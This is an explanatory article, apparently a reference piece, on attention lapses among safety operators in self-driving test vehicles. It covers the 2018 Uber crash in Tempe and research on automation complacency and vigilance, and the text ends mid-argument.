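# Attention Lapses of Safety Operators in Autonomous Vehicle Test Fleets

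## What a safety operator is asked to do

A safety operator is a trained person who rides in a self-driving test vehicle on public roads, monitors the automated system and takes control when needed. Companies and regulators also use the terms "test driver" and "safety driver", and engineering standards use "in-vehicle fallback test driver". The job exists because the software is unfinished. Developers can make some progress with simulation and closed tracks, but Templeton argued in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) that nobody will trust a car to drive alone until it has a good record on real roads. The car needs a safety operator while it builds that record.

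Templeton compares the operator to a driving instructor, who lets the learner drive but keeps a foot near a second brake pedal. The comparison weakens over time because supervising a test car goes on far longer than teaching a teenager, and the car becomes harder to keep watching as it improves. Lapses in attention became a public issue in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Drivers of ordinary cars with systems such as Tesla Autopilot do much the same monitoring, but they are not trained or paid for it.

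### A test drive

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), in its 2019 best practice for test drivers, recommends a pre-drive briefing at least once a day on software changes, situations the system is known to handle badly, the route and the weather. Before setting off, the crew then walks round the vehicle to check its tyres, lights and sensors.

While the system drives, the operator's one responsibility is safe operation, which AVSC divides into two functions: anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle if one occurs. Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*, written after the Tempe crash, describes the operator's fingers as lightly cupped around the steering wheel, with a foot hovering over the pedals. The operator watches the traffic as any driver would, and also watches how the car responds to it. If there is a cyclist ahead, for example,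 the operator has to notice whether the car has begun to slow and, if it has not, decide how long to wait before taking over.

Deciding when to take over is a matter of judgement. Most interventions come when the operator finds a situation tricky, before anything has plainly gone wrong. Argo AI, a company then developing self-driving technology for Ford, had a "no heroes" policy. Its president, Peter Rander, told Axios that the car should experience life on the road, but that operators who give it too much leeway invite bad outcomes. An operator who takes over early deprives the engineers of evidence about what the software would have done, but waiting too long may get someone hurt.

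Operators also record what they see. When two people share the car, the one in the passenger seat usually has a laptop and does most of the annotating. After the trip, the crew reviews odd behaviour and unplanned interventions with the engineers. AVSC's cabin rules forbid the operator a personal phone and ban eating, smoking, headphones, and conversation about anything except the safe operation of the vehicle. AVSC suggests a baseline of one 15-minute break for every two hours of automated driving. Hard braking by Waymo and Zoox cars has injured test drivers, according to Mogg's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026), and Richman's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026) reports that some of them needed months off work.

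### The same duty at different automation levels

SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale of driving automation that regulators commonly use. Partial automation (Level 2), such as Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the human must watch the road throughout. Conditional automation (Level 3) lets the human stop watching, but they may have to take back control at short notice. A Level 4 system does all the driving within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if it cannot continue. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Level 3 and above.

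A test car may aim at Level 4, but the level describes the car's design, not the operator's job. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman therefore sorts people by role. A "supervisor" monitors the automation continuously and steps in when necessary, "even if the vehicle does not ask for help". Koopman's example is a driver using automated lane-following, but the definition fits the operator of a Level 4 prototype just as well. Similarly, under *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) regulations adopted in 2026, a test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the driving environment, supervises the system and can take physical control at any time.

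The two groups differ in how they are selected, trained and monitored for that duty. The buyer of a Level 2 car needs only an ordinary licence. A California test driver must have held one for three years with no more than one violation point and no at-fault injury crash, and must have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. Axios reported that test driver training typically lasts a month or more, in the classroom and on a track, where instructors inject faults without warning, such as a hard left turn of the steering wheel. AVSC also recommends that companies test operators for drugs, select people who expect the technology to fail, and record their alertness or gaze with a monitoring system.

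Safety operators are paid to watch, usually in stints of about two hours, and they answer to an employer. The employer may be a contractor; Mogg names the transport company Transdev as the employer of Waymo's test drivers. A Level 2 driver, by contrast, is travelling somewhere and answers to nobody in the car. Operators also supervise software that may have changed since the previous trip, so the car's good handling of a junction on one trip is weak evidence of how it will handle it on the next.

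Findings about mechanisms ought to carry over reasonably well between car owners and safety operators, because both watch a machine that is nearly always right, and a month of training does not change the nervous system. Findings about frequencies are harder to transfer. The rate at which car owners pick up their phones is a poor estimate for operators whose employer bans phones and films the cabin, and owners cannot be assumed to perform as well as operators drilled in fault injection. Operators are also at a disadvantage in some ways, since they spend far more hours at the task, often on the same streets. Level 3 experiments need the most care, because their participants are allowed to look away until an alarm calls them back. Industry guidance makes some of these distinctions too. AVSC limits its best practice to Levels 4 and 5. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype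 Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) also covers Level 3 prototypes, but neither document is a guide for Level 2 drivers.

### When control changes hands

A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual control, started by the system or by the human. AVSC avoids the word because in everyday use it includes switching the system off for a rest break or at the end of a test. California's testing rules long used a narrower meaning, covering only cases where the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over at once, and companies had to report these every year. The reports are a poor record of attention, since an operator who misses a hazard may produce no disengagement.

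A takeover request is a sound, light or vibration that signals the human to take control. Takeover time runs from that request, or from the moment a hazard becomes visible, to the human's first braking, steering or button press. The time budget runs from the same starting point until the vehicle would collide or reach the system's limit.

In a hypothetical case, a test car is travelling at 25 mph, about 11 metres per second, when a stalled van comes into view 45 metres ahead and the software fails to detect it. The time budget is about four seconds. An operator who brakes firmly (at 6 metres per second squared) after 1.5 seconds stops about 18 metres short of the van. An operator who first spends two seconds looking at a screen, and then takes the same 1.5 seconds to react, has a takeover time of 3.5 seconds. That is within the time budget, but the car still hits the van at about 16 mph because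 the budget must also cover braking.

No takeover request sounded in that case, which is how the operator's task differs from a Level 3 driver's. If a sensor stops working, the software can detect the fault and sound a warning. In a silent failure, such as mistaking a van for empty road, the software detects no fault and gives no warning, so only a human watching the road can catch the error. Koopman uses the same test to tell roles apart. A person who must notice the problem is supervising, whereas a person whom the system prompts for a decision has a different job, which does not require continuous monitoring.

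Engineers can add alerts for some failures that would otherwise be silent. Templeton suggested a tone whenever the software ignores an object as a "sensor ghost", or false reading, and also considered a separate collision detector with its own alarm. However, a cruder detector may sound too many false alarms, and an operator who trusts the alerts has more reason to look away.

### How rare the critical moment can be

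Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet's cars average 25 mph and need one intervention every 10,000 miles, or every 400 hours. An operator who supervises for six hours a day would wait about 67 working days, more than three months, for that intervention, and might then have four seconds to act.

Actual intervention rates have varied enormously. Templeton cites a reported 13 miles between interventions at Uber and a figure of 80,000 miles that Waymo once gave. At 25 mph, that is one intervention about every half hour and one every 3,200 hours. Each company did its own counting, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking them, but they describe very different jobs. Interventions would keep an operator busy at the Uber rate, while an operator at the Waymo rate could work full time for a year and a half without needing to intervene.

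Templeton judges the risk by treating the car and operator as one system. If the car needs help every 10,000 miles and the operator misses one such moment in 100, an error gets past both once per million miles. For comparison, Templeton puts an ordinary driver's rate of police-reported accidents at about one per 500,000 miles. The calculation assumes that the operator's miss rate stays the same as the car improves, which Templeton doubts. If the car improves to needing help every 100,000 miles but the operator, with less to catch, misses one moment in ten, the combined rate is still one per million miles and testing is no safer. If the operator misses more than one in ten, testing the improved car is more dangerous than testing the original.

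### Who still tests with people on board

Companies still use safety operators to test autonomous vehicles, even though cars with no one at the wheel are now common in several American cities. In June 2025, 30 companies held California permits to test with a safety driver, while six held permits for driverless testing and three for commercial deployment, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the state in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). This total includes miles with and without a driver. Waymo reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

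Companies usually test with an operator in the driver's seat before they test with the seat empty. Nuro supplies the driving system for Uber's planned robotaxi service in Lucid cars. Faisal (2026) recounted in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* that Nuro tested around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston from December 2025, with an operator in every driver's seat. On November 24, 2026, the partners announced tests with the seat empty, which Moon (2026) covered in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*. Driverless service does not end a company's need for operators. Richman found that Zoox still had test drivers working in modified Toyota Highlanders in July 2026.

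California law sustains the demand for safety operators. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules in April that require every developer to begin with a safety driver and complete 50,000 test miles before going driverless. The requirement is 500,000 miles for heavy autonomous vehicles, which the state had previously kept off its roads. A company must also keep its permit for testing with a driver for as long as it tests without one. At 25 mph, 50,000 miles takes 2,000 hours of watching, which would include five moments that mattered at the illustrative rate above.

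### Five kinds of lapse

An operator can miss such a moment in five ways, which call for different remedies:

- Visual distraction: the operator is looking at something other than the road, such as a phone.
- Automation complacency: the operator checks the system too little, typically because it rarely fails.
- Vigilance decrement: the operator keeps watching but detects fewer rare signals as time on the task goes on.
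- Fatigue: the operator is sleepy from lack of rest, or worn down by monotony and having too little to do.
- Expectation mismatch: the operator sees the hazard and does not act, expecting the car to deal with it.

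## Visual distraction and the Tempe crash

An operator whose mind has wandered may still notice movement ahead, but one who is looking down at a screen can miss a person in plain view. Researchers measure visual distraction by recording the target and length of each off-road glance, meaning a look away from the road ahead. Length matters because a car at 45 mph travels 66 feet every second, or 330 feet during a five-second glance.

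Some of these looks are part of the job. In 2018, operators in Uber's test cars had to glance at a tablet to log odd behaviour by the software. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18 of that year is an unusually well-documented case of an operator looking away for too long, because a camera filmed her while the car's computers recorded what they detected. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame for them.

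### The drive

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), had fitted with its own automated driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had worked for ATG since June 2017. She was alone because ATG had cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five months earlier. By 9:58 p.m. the car had spent 39 minutes on public roads and was finishing its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route that Vasquez had already worked about 70 times.

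On that part of the route, North Mill Avenue passes under a highway in a long, gentle curve and then straightens. The road was dry and the streetlights were on. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median on the left, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

The car had previously signalled Vasquez to take over only once, about 19 minutes before the crash, with an alert that the system was disengaging. She took the wheel three seconds later, logged the event on the tablet and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. She did not touch the tablet again.

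### Where the operator looked

The NTSB timed Vasquez's glances from the video. The car was moving for 31.5 of the 39 minutes, and for 34 percent of that time, nearly 11 minutes, she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, in which a car at the 45 mph speed limit travels a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of North Mill Avenue.

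In the almost three minutes before the crash, the safety operator looked down 23 times. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The last one began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it.

Tempe police separately reviewed the video and counted 204 downward looks in the 11.8 miles before the crash, or about one every 100 yards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that the operator's downward glances averaged 2.56 seconds. The police also calculated that her eyes were off the road for nearly a third of the time the car was moving, so the two analyses agree closely on the total.

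A five-second look was therefore not unusual on this trip. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment while the car was moving, Vasquez would have had about a one-in-three chance of looking down at the time.

### What the car was doing

The car's sensors detected Herzberg, probably before an ordinary driver would have noticed her, but the software did not determine that she was crossing the road. The sequence below combines the car's data with the video of Vasquez.

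| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes that she is stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
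| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
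| 0.2 | Suppression ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each reclassification made the prediction worse. It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, none of which seemed likely to enter the Volvo's path until the last moment or so.

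ATG had added the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt change in braking. It gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. If the danger remained after one second, the car braked hard only when doing so within its limits would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

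No alert sounded when the delay began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car alerted the operator at that moment, but the NTSB places the only alert at 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. The car had slowed slightly from about 45 mph, but mainly because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction.

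### What an attentive operator could have done

The NTSB also estimated how long an attentive driver would have had to respond. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision, when Herzberg had just entered the lane to the left of the Volvo's. The sensors had detected her 1.7 seconds earlier, but drivers in a curve do not usually scan beyond their own lane, so the NTSB reasoned that even an attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened.

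Tempe police found that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that road surface. At that rate, it would have stopped from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds. The NTSB calculated that the car would have stopped short of Herzberg if the operator had begun full braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. The limit was 3.5 seconds when measured from the first sensor detection. The NTSB rounded these figures to estimate that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect her and begin to respond.

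The lower limit looks conservative. It is close to the time to impact minus the stopping time (3.9 minus 2.1 seconds), but a braking car covers less ground than one travelling at constant speed for the same time. At 0.92 g the Volvo needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. That left 173 of the 243 feet, or about 2.7 seconds at that speed, for the operator to react. The operator in the earlier stalled-van example, who needed 1.5 seconds to react, would have met either limit. Someone who needed 2.5 seconds would have missed the NTSB's limit but still stopped about 12 feet short. Even braking too late to stop would have helped, since a slower car does less harm and gives a pedestrian more time to get clear.

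Vasquez looked up about one second before the crash. The car was then roughly 60 feet from the point of impact and needed about 65 feet to stop, so it would have hit Herzberg even if full braking had begun at that instant.

All of this depends on Herzberg having been visible, and the dashcam video that police released was a poor guide to what a person could see. Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before impact, which seemed to support an earlier statement by Sylvia Moir, the police chief at the time. Wired recounts that Moir said soon after the crash that it would have been hard to avoid in any mode because Herzberg came out of the shadows. But when Phoenix New Times, a local newspaper, filmed the scene at the same time of night about a week later, its footage showed more light on the road. The newspaper also reports that experts from Wolf Technical Services could not explain why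 Uber's video was underexposed.

Four days after the crash, police drove the same Volvo towards an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. That distance is a maximum and does not predict when an ordinary driver would have noticed Herzberg, because the police driver was moving at 5 mph and knew there was a pedestrian to find. The NTSB's work is better evidence. Its investigators visited the site at night and found that the streetlights lit her route well enough. They also analysed the sight lines and found that nothing blocked the view of her from the operator's seat during the last 5.6 seconds before impact. Police later concluded that Vasquez could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching the road.

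*Death By Uber 1*, Green's human-factors review of the crash, rejects the police estimates of both sight distance and reaction time. Among other objections, Green argues that police assumed the reactions of someone driving an ordinary car, although people supervising automation respond more slowly. This is a fair criticism of any claim that a typical supervisor would certainly have stopped in time, but a weaker one of the NTSB's more limited finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The braking distances allow for some delay in responding, but not for five seconds spent looking away.

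### The emergency braking that was switched off

The Volvo's factory-installed collision-avoidance system, City Safety, could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. It worked when a person was driving, but ATG had set it to switch off whenever Uber's automated system was in control. Volvo and ATG explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

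After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. The engineers could not reconstruct Herzberg's movements exactly, so they ran 20 variants with different walking speeds and crossing angles. According to the NTSB, the simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variants because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

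Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 44 mph, slightly above the 43 mph limit for which the system's pedestrian function was designed. Independent evidence still supports Volvo's findings. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

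The warning would have come about 1.5 seconds before Vasquez looked up on her own. She might still not have reacted in time, since she had taken three seconds to respond to the routine alert earlier in the trip. Automatic braking would not have depended on her response. Uber's own system was a weaker substitute because it capped braking at 0.71 g and would not brake hard just to soften an impact.

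Vasquez may not have known about any of this. Her lawyers later argued that Uber had told operators Volvo's automatic braking was always active, according to Phoenix New Times' *Was the Backup Driver in an Uber Autonomous Car Crash Wrongfully Charged?*. If so, she was relying on protection the car did not have. By the time ATG resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it had resolved the technical conflict by changing the frequency of its own radars and working out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, so City Safety could stay on. ATG had also removed the one-second delay. In its own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

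### The dispute over the phones

The video shows Vasquez looking down, but not what she was looking at. Her account has changed over time. On the night of the crash, she told police she had been monitoring the self-driving interface. Wired reports that she repeated this to NTSB investigators in April 2018, adding that her personal phone was in her purse behind her and her work phone was on the passenger seat.

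The NTSB found evidence against the account that Vasquez was looking at the tablet. The tablet had recorded no touch for 19 minutes and had displayed nothing that required a response. Vasquez was also looking below it, at the bottom of the console. About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera had filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack and putting it there.

Police then obtained records from the streaming service Hulu. Fortune (2018) reported that Vasquez's account had been playing the talent show *The Voice* for about 42 minutes before the crash and stopped at 9:59 p.m. The streaming began at 9:16, so it covered the whole trip on public roads. According to the police report, her face seemed at times to "show a smirk or laugh" while she was looking down.

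Her lawyers offered a different explanation in 2021, after prosecutors had charged her with negligent homicide. They said the phone by the console was her work phone, in a black case. Uber, they said, allowed operators to use it on the road to message the company on Slack, a workplace chat service. They said her personal phone, in a gold case, was on the passenger seat, and that she was only listening to the show through an earpiece, which Uber also permitted. Tempe police stood by their investigation. Phoenix New Times wrote that the lawyers' theory did not fully explain why she kept looking at the console.

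The Hulu records prove that the show was playing, but not that she was watching it. The NTSB noticed a slot below the tablet that could have held a phone within easy view of the driver's seat, but the video does not show whether she used it. The defence account fits the records, since the defence accepts that her personal phone was streaming. However, this account puts both phones in different places from those she described in 2018, and it would mean that she was looking down at work messages for much of the trip, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Slack's logs for those minutes would test the claim better than anything from Hulu. Green accepts the Slack explanation as fact, but this evidence does not establish it.

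Whether the operator was watching television on her personal phone or reading messages on a device her employer had supplied, her eyes were off the road for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The distinction matters more for prevention, because a ban on personal phones is a sensible response to an operator watching television but would do nothing about messages on a work device.

### Probable cause

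The NTSB named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system's operation, "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed five contributing factors:

- ATG's procedures for assessing safety risks were inadequate.
- ATG's oversight of its operators was ineffective.
- ATG lacked adequate mechanisms for addressing automation complacency among operators.
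- Herzberg, who was impaired by drugs, crossed the road outside a crosswalk.
- The Arizona Department of Transportation's oversight of automated vehicle testing was insufficient.

The NTSB attributed all three of ATG's failings to an inadequate safety culture and called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

It also ruled out lack of training or experience as a factor. Vasquez had a valid licence, had completed ATG's three-week course and later refreshers, and had received an award for her performance in late 2017. Investigators also found no mechanical fault in the car.

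The NTSB also ruled out impairment, but nobody tested the operator for alcohol or drugs. A police officer trained to recognise drug impairment examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a blood test, and ATG did not carry out the post-crash test that its policy required.

The evidence on fatigue is similarly indirect. From interviews, phone records and witness accounts, investigators found that she had the opportunity to sleep for seven hours after her previous shift, which got her home at 3:15 a.m., and for more than 12 hours on each of the two nights before that. On the day of the crash, she made a round trip of more than 200 miles to Tucson before starting work at 7:30 p.m. IEEE Spectrum reports that the cameras recorded her yawning occasionally. None of this shows that she was short of sleep, and she had been driving or supervising for only about 45 minutes when the crash happened.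 Such records are less useful for detecting drowsiness caused by monotony, which can affect someone who has slept well.

Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis. Green says the investigators showed that dozens of uneventful laps would make anyone less vigilant, but then named the operator as the cause and Uber as only a contributor. The physical evidence partly supports Green's objection to ranking the operator above Uber. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and an operator watching the road would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. According to Volvo's simulation, so would the braking system that ATG had switched off.

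## Automation complacency and declining vigilance

The NTSB attributed Vasquez's long looks away from the road to automation complacency, a term from aviation research. Its report gives two definitions. One, taken from a NASA report, is self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that the system is working properly. The other is behavioural, and refers to insufficient attention to an automated system and its output, typically because the system rarely fails. Researchers can test the behavioural definition more easily because they can count the failures a person catches but can only ask about self-satisfaction.

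The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect events the longer they keep watch. It can occur without automation, for example in a lookout on a sailing ship.

Complacency depends on how reliable the system has seemed, and the vigilance decrement depends on how long the person has been watching, so either can occur without the other. An operator may be complacent in the first minute of a shift because the car has handled the same junctions for weeks. A new operator who distrusts the software may check it constantly and still notice less after half an hour. A rest break should help the new operator, but it probably wouldn't change the complacent operator's trust in the car.

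### The clock test

Vigilance research grew out of a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a patrol went on, although well trained and with good reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and Norman Mackworth devised the clock test, published in 1948. According to Noyes's short history of the field, participants watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and had to spot an occasional double step.

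Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Noyes adds that they took longer to respond, and that they did better with shorter work periods, breaks and feedback. Later experiments on many other tasks found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. If the decline is as fast in test drives, the break AVSC suggests after two hours of automated driving comes long after most of it has happened.

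An observer may miss a signal because of a loss of sensitivity, meaning that they have become worse at telling signals from background events. They may also miss it because of a stricter criterion, meaning that they perceive the difference as well as before but want stronger evidence before responding. False alarms help distinguish the two, because a stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as detections. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the decline in detections over time often reflects a stricter criterion, perhaps because observers learn how rare the signals are. Losses of sensitivity seem to occur only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or rapid events.

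A company running a test fleet can counter a stricter criterion by telling its operators to intervene early, as Argo AI did with its "no heroes" policy, but such instructions will not restore lost sensitivity.

Rare signals are also harder to detect at any point in a watch. People who start with frequent signals keep some of their advantage when signals later become rare, which supports injecting faults during operator training. Detection does not always decline with time on watch. In several experiments on complex displays with 6 to 36 signal sources, it hardly declined over several hours, although observers missed some signals throughout. In another experiment, detection did not decline once several hundred practice trials had made it automatic. The clock test alone is therefore weak evidence about vigilance in cars, because a city street is a complex display and experienced drivers recognise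 pedestrians with little effort.

### Constant and varying reliability

The first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance came much later, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier technical report, describes the design in detail.

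Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation on a computer. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand, while software detected and corrected malfunctions on four gauges. Participants knew that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any malfunction it missed within ten seconds, before the fault cleared. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. In one group, the software caught 14 of them in every block for half the participants and 9 in every block for the rest. In the other group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

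The groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all 11 later blocks. After the fourth block, people with varying automation caught more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the software missed, while those with constant automation continued to catch few. Both groups had been watching for the same length of time, so time on task cannot explain the gap. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

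Participants whose software caught 56 percent of malfunctions did not differ significantly in complacency from those whose software caught 87.5 percent. In this experiment, complacency depended on reliability staying constant and on participants having other tasks to do. Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1993 that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whatever the reliability. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, likewise found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

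A safety operator who only watches the road resembles the participants who did well. The resemblance weakens when the operator also has to log events on a tablet, as Uber's lone operators did, and disappears when the operator picks up a phone. Frequent software updates may give test fleets the benefit of varying reliability, but only if operators can see the change. In the experiment, the number of failures left to the human switched between two and seven every ten minutes, whereas two versions of a mature driving system may both run for days without a visible mistake.

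Checking a dependable machine less often could also be a sensible use of limited attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tests this idea by working out the best checking strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task. That strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability, and in data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less well by the model's measure. The 1992 design suggests why reliability might not matter. Each fault cleared after ten seconds, so anyone who wanted to catch them all had to look at least that often, whether there were two faults or seven. Likewise, an operator with four seconds to deal with a stalled van needs to look up just as often whether the last failure was an hour or three months ago.

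### Hazard detection during a drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested vigilance in a driving simulator in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*. For 40 minutes, 22 young adults sat in a simulated self-driving car and pressed a button whenever they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously at an intersection, a hazard the automation could not detect. They caught 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also found the work difficult and stressful.

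Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a later, larger experiment by the same team. Sixty licensed drivers, mostly students, handed over their phones and watches for a simulated drive along a foggy rural road at 60 mph. A stopped car appeared every two or four seconds and stayed visible for about a third of a second. The hazards were the roughly one in 19 cars that stuck out 15 inches into the lane. Detection fell by 6 to 20 percent between the first ten minutes and the last, depending on the condition, and the only clear drop came between the first ten minutes and the second. Even in the first ten minutes, the best-performing group detected only about 88 percent of the hazards.

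Complacency is a poor explanation for these results. The participants knew that the car could not detect the hazards, and they had no phone to use. In the larger experiment, their false alarms also fell, which suggests a stricter criterion for reporting hazards, but a separate measure showed that their sensitivity had declined as well. The stricter criterion may partly result from the experiment's design, because hazards were more common in the practice drive than in the main one.

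The figures do not transfer directly to a test fleet. The simulator probably made detection too hard in one respect, because a real pedestrian is usually in view for several seconds and longer-lasting signals are easier to detect. But rarer signals are harder to detect, and the simulator's hazards came at least once every 75 seconds on average, while the operator in the earlier illustration waits 400 hours for a critical moment.

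Neither experiment included people driving by hand, who also lose concentration on a long trip. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton added that comparison in 2022. In the simulator, performance held steady over time when participants drove manually, but with partial automation they raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles. A later experiment tested drivers on real roads in a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan. According to the journal introduction *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, performance declined more in Level 2 driving than in manual driving, by an amount that varied between cars. That experiment measured how quickly drivers responded to a separate detection task, so it is evidence of reduced alertness rather than of missed hazards.

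Time in the car can also help. In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, participants who had already met more of the drive's events looked sooner at a dangerous oncoming car and were less likely to react to a pedestrian who never stepped into the road. They may have learned which events mattered, and an operator who repeats one route could learn in the same way. Such learning helps only with hazards that resemble earlier ones.

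### Depleted resources or too little to do

Researchers disagree about why detection declines. Some think watching closely uses up mental resources faster than they can recover. Others attribute the decline to underload, in which monotony leaves people with so little to do that their attention drifts. The two explanations predict opposite effects from a busier task, which should worsen depletion but ease underload.

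Greenlee's larger experiment tested this by varying how often the stopped cars appeared and whether drivers could predict the side of the road. Drivers detected fewer hazards when the cars appeared more often and when the side was unpredictable, and they rated their workload as high in every condition. These results favour the depletion account, but it also predicts a steeper decline over time when demands are higher. The busiest condition did show the largest decline, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

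In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) argue that underload explains declining vigilance. Drivers using partial automation on a highway have very little to do for long periods. Most real trips are like this, unlike simulator tasks that require a judgement every two to four seconds. Comparisons with manual driving also seem to favour underload, because people who steer and brake stay more alert than people who only watch, despite the added work. A supporter of the depletion account could reply that steering takes an experienced driver very little effort.

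Vigilance may lapse because workload is too high on some trips and too low on others. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload visual behavior and engagement*, treat both as threats to vigilance. An operator may be overloaded in dense city traffic and underloaded when repeating a quiet loop at night. Extra duties might help on the quiet loop but do harm in traffic, while rest breaks make sense in both settings.

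### Does a better system make a worse monitor?

Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants, pointed out that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be. Designers automate normal operation and leave abnormal conditions to a person. The NTSB applied a stronger version of this idea to test cars, saying that the better the automation, the more likely the operator is to become complacent and miss its failures. The further conclusion that improving the software can make testing more dangerous depends on three premises.

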